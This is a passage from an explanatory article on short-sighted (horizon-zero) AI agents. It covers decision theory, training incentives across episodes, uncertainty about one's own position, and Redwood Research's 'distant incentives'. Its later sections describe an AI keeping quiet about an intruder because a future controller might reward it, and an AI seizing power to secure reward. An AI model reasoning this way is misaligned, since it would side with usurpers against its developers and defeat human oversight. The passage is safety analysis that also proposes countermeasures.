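| refrain now | −10 | 0 |

If the two choices always match, only two of these outcomes are possible: −9 if both press and 0 if both refrain. The agent therefore expects to be 9 better off if it refrains, even though it counts only the current episode. If the agent thinks its predecessor made the same choice only with probability p, pressing has an expected reward of 1 − 10p and refraining has −10(1 − p), so refraining is better when p is above 0.55.

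Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this reasoning is good. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action only by what it causes. Refraining now can't change what the predecessor did, and pressing gives 1 more in each column, so by that standard the agent should press. Other theories also take into account what the choice reveals about similar agents, or treat it as settling what every copy of the program does, so an agent that follows one of them may refrain.

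Designers could therefore try to build agents that ignore such correlations. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls this a "dumb decision theory" and considers causal decision theory a partial example. It objects that an agent following causal decision theory would change how it makes decisions, because other theories earn more in many problems involving these correlations. This objection is stronger for agents that value later rewards, because a horizon-zero agent has no reason to change its future decisions unless the change also brings immediate reward.

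### Incentives across episodes

The training method affects which of these agents is likely to emerge. Suppose a method compares pressing with refraining within an episode and reinforces whichever action earned more. Pressing earns 1 more than refraining whatever the predecessor did, so the agent learns to press.

Another method is to train many agents side by side and copy those with the highest total scores. If each agent plays a long series of episodes, one that always presses gets 1 − 10 = −9 in every episode after the first, and one that never presses gets 0. The method therefore copies the agents that don't press. Comparing total scores creates an incentive to look after later episodes, even if the designer sets γ to 0 throughout and no agent reasons about its predecessors or gives weight to the next episode.

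Krueger and colleagues had already examined this kind of problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using a test based on the prisoner's dilemma. In the discussion of *Open Problems with Myopia*, one contributor cites this work on what happens in practice when one episode can affect the next. Another uses it to suggest that selecting whole policies could encourage agents to cooperate across episodes, while current methods, which reinforce single actions, should teach them to defect. A designer who wants short-sighted agents therefore has to check every stage of training, including how developers choose which version to keep.

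### Not knowing which player you are

A short-sighted agent can also act as if it cared about others when it is uncertain about its own situation. In another example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, two agents play a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, but the game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions before it assigns rewards. An agent that defects against a cooperator then has an even chance of getting the cooperator's reward.

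| Own action | Other's action | Reward if not swapped | Reward if swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cooperate | defect | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| defect | cooperate | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| defect | defect | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Without swapping, defecting against a cooperator brings 2 instead of 1, and against a defector both actions bring −1. With a 50% chance of a swap, cooperating is better on average whatever the other agent does, by 0.5 against a cooperator and by 1.5 against a defector. Any chance above one third is enough, because if the chance is q, defecting against a cooperator brings 2 − 3q on average, which is less than 1 when q is above one third.

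Each agent here is a horizon-zero agent in the strict sense, since it maximises only its expected immediate reward. It cooperates because it may receive the reward for the other agent's action. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players cooperate for the sake of later rounds, but here there are none.

The same thing can happen when an agent doesn't know what time it is. Suppose pressing the button gives a reward of 1 now but takes 10 from every agent that acts after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is already past that step won't press the button, since it may be one of the agents that lose reward. Similarly, an AI that can't tell whether it is still in training might give up some immediate reward to protect a later version of itself, because it may already be that version.

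### Rewards that arrive much later

As with the building firm that decides once a year, a horizon of zero doesn't limit when the current step's reward arrives. This could matter for an AI that seeks reward and expects other people or AIs to influence its rewards. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how such an AI might respond to *distant incentives*. Whoever ends up in control of the AI could later reward the past actions that helped them, and this would take almost none of their resources. If the AI foresees this, it may help them now, even if they never communicate with it.

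For example, suppose the developers will give an AI a reward of 1 for reporting an intruder. The AI thinks there is a 1% chance that the intruder will eventually take control and give it a reward of 1,000 for having kept quiet, so keeping quiet has an expected reward of 10. If the AI treats that later reward as part of the reward for its current action, giving no weight to later steps doesn't stop it from keeping quiet. To prefer reporting the intruder, it would also have to care little about rewards that arrive late in calendar time.

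The AI might also suspect that it is in a simulation run by a future victor, who will reward it immediately for making the right choice. This suspicion could influence even an AI that disregards later rewards. Redwood Research considers this kind of influence plausible but quite uncertain.

Redwood Research argues that an AI that cares only about its current action is less dangerous than one that cares about a whole episode, because seizing power in a single action is nearly impossible. How dangerous the second kind is depends on how long it thinks the episode lasts. If it treats its entire period of use as one episode, seizing power could be a way to secure a high reward.

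An AI that cares only about the reward for its current action faces two obstacles to cooperating across actions. Once it controlled the rewards, it would gain nothing by repaying the earlier actions that had helped. At each action, it would also prefer to leave the risk of getting caught to other actions. But repayment would take so little that even a slight concern for its other actions, or a loose habit of honouring good bargains, might be enough. Redwood Research therefore takes little comfort from these obstacles.

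Developers could make distant incentives less attractive by showing the AI that they are likely to stay in control and will reward it for supporting them. They could also try to train it to respond only to rewards they set. One proposal is to train several copies of an AI in situations that look identical but have reward functions designed by different people, then release only the copy trained on the developers' rewards.
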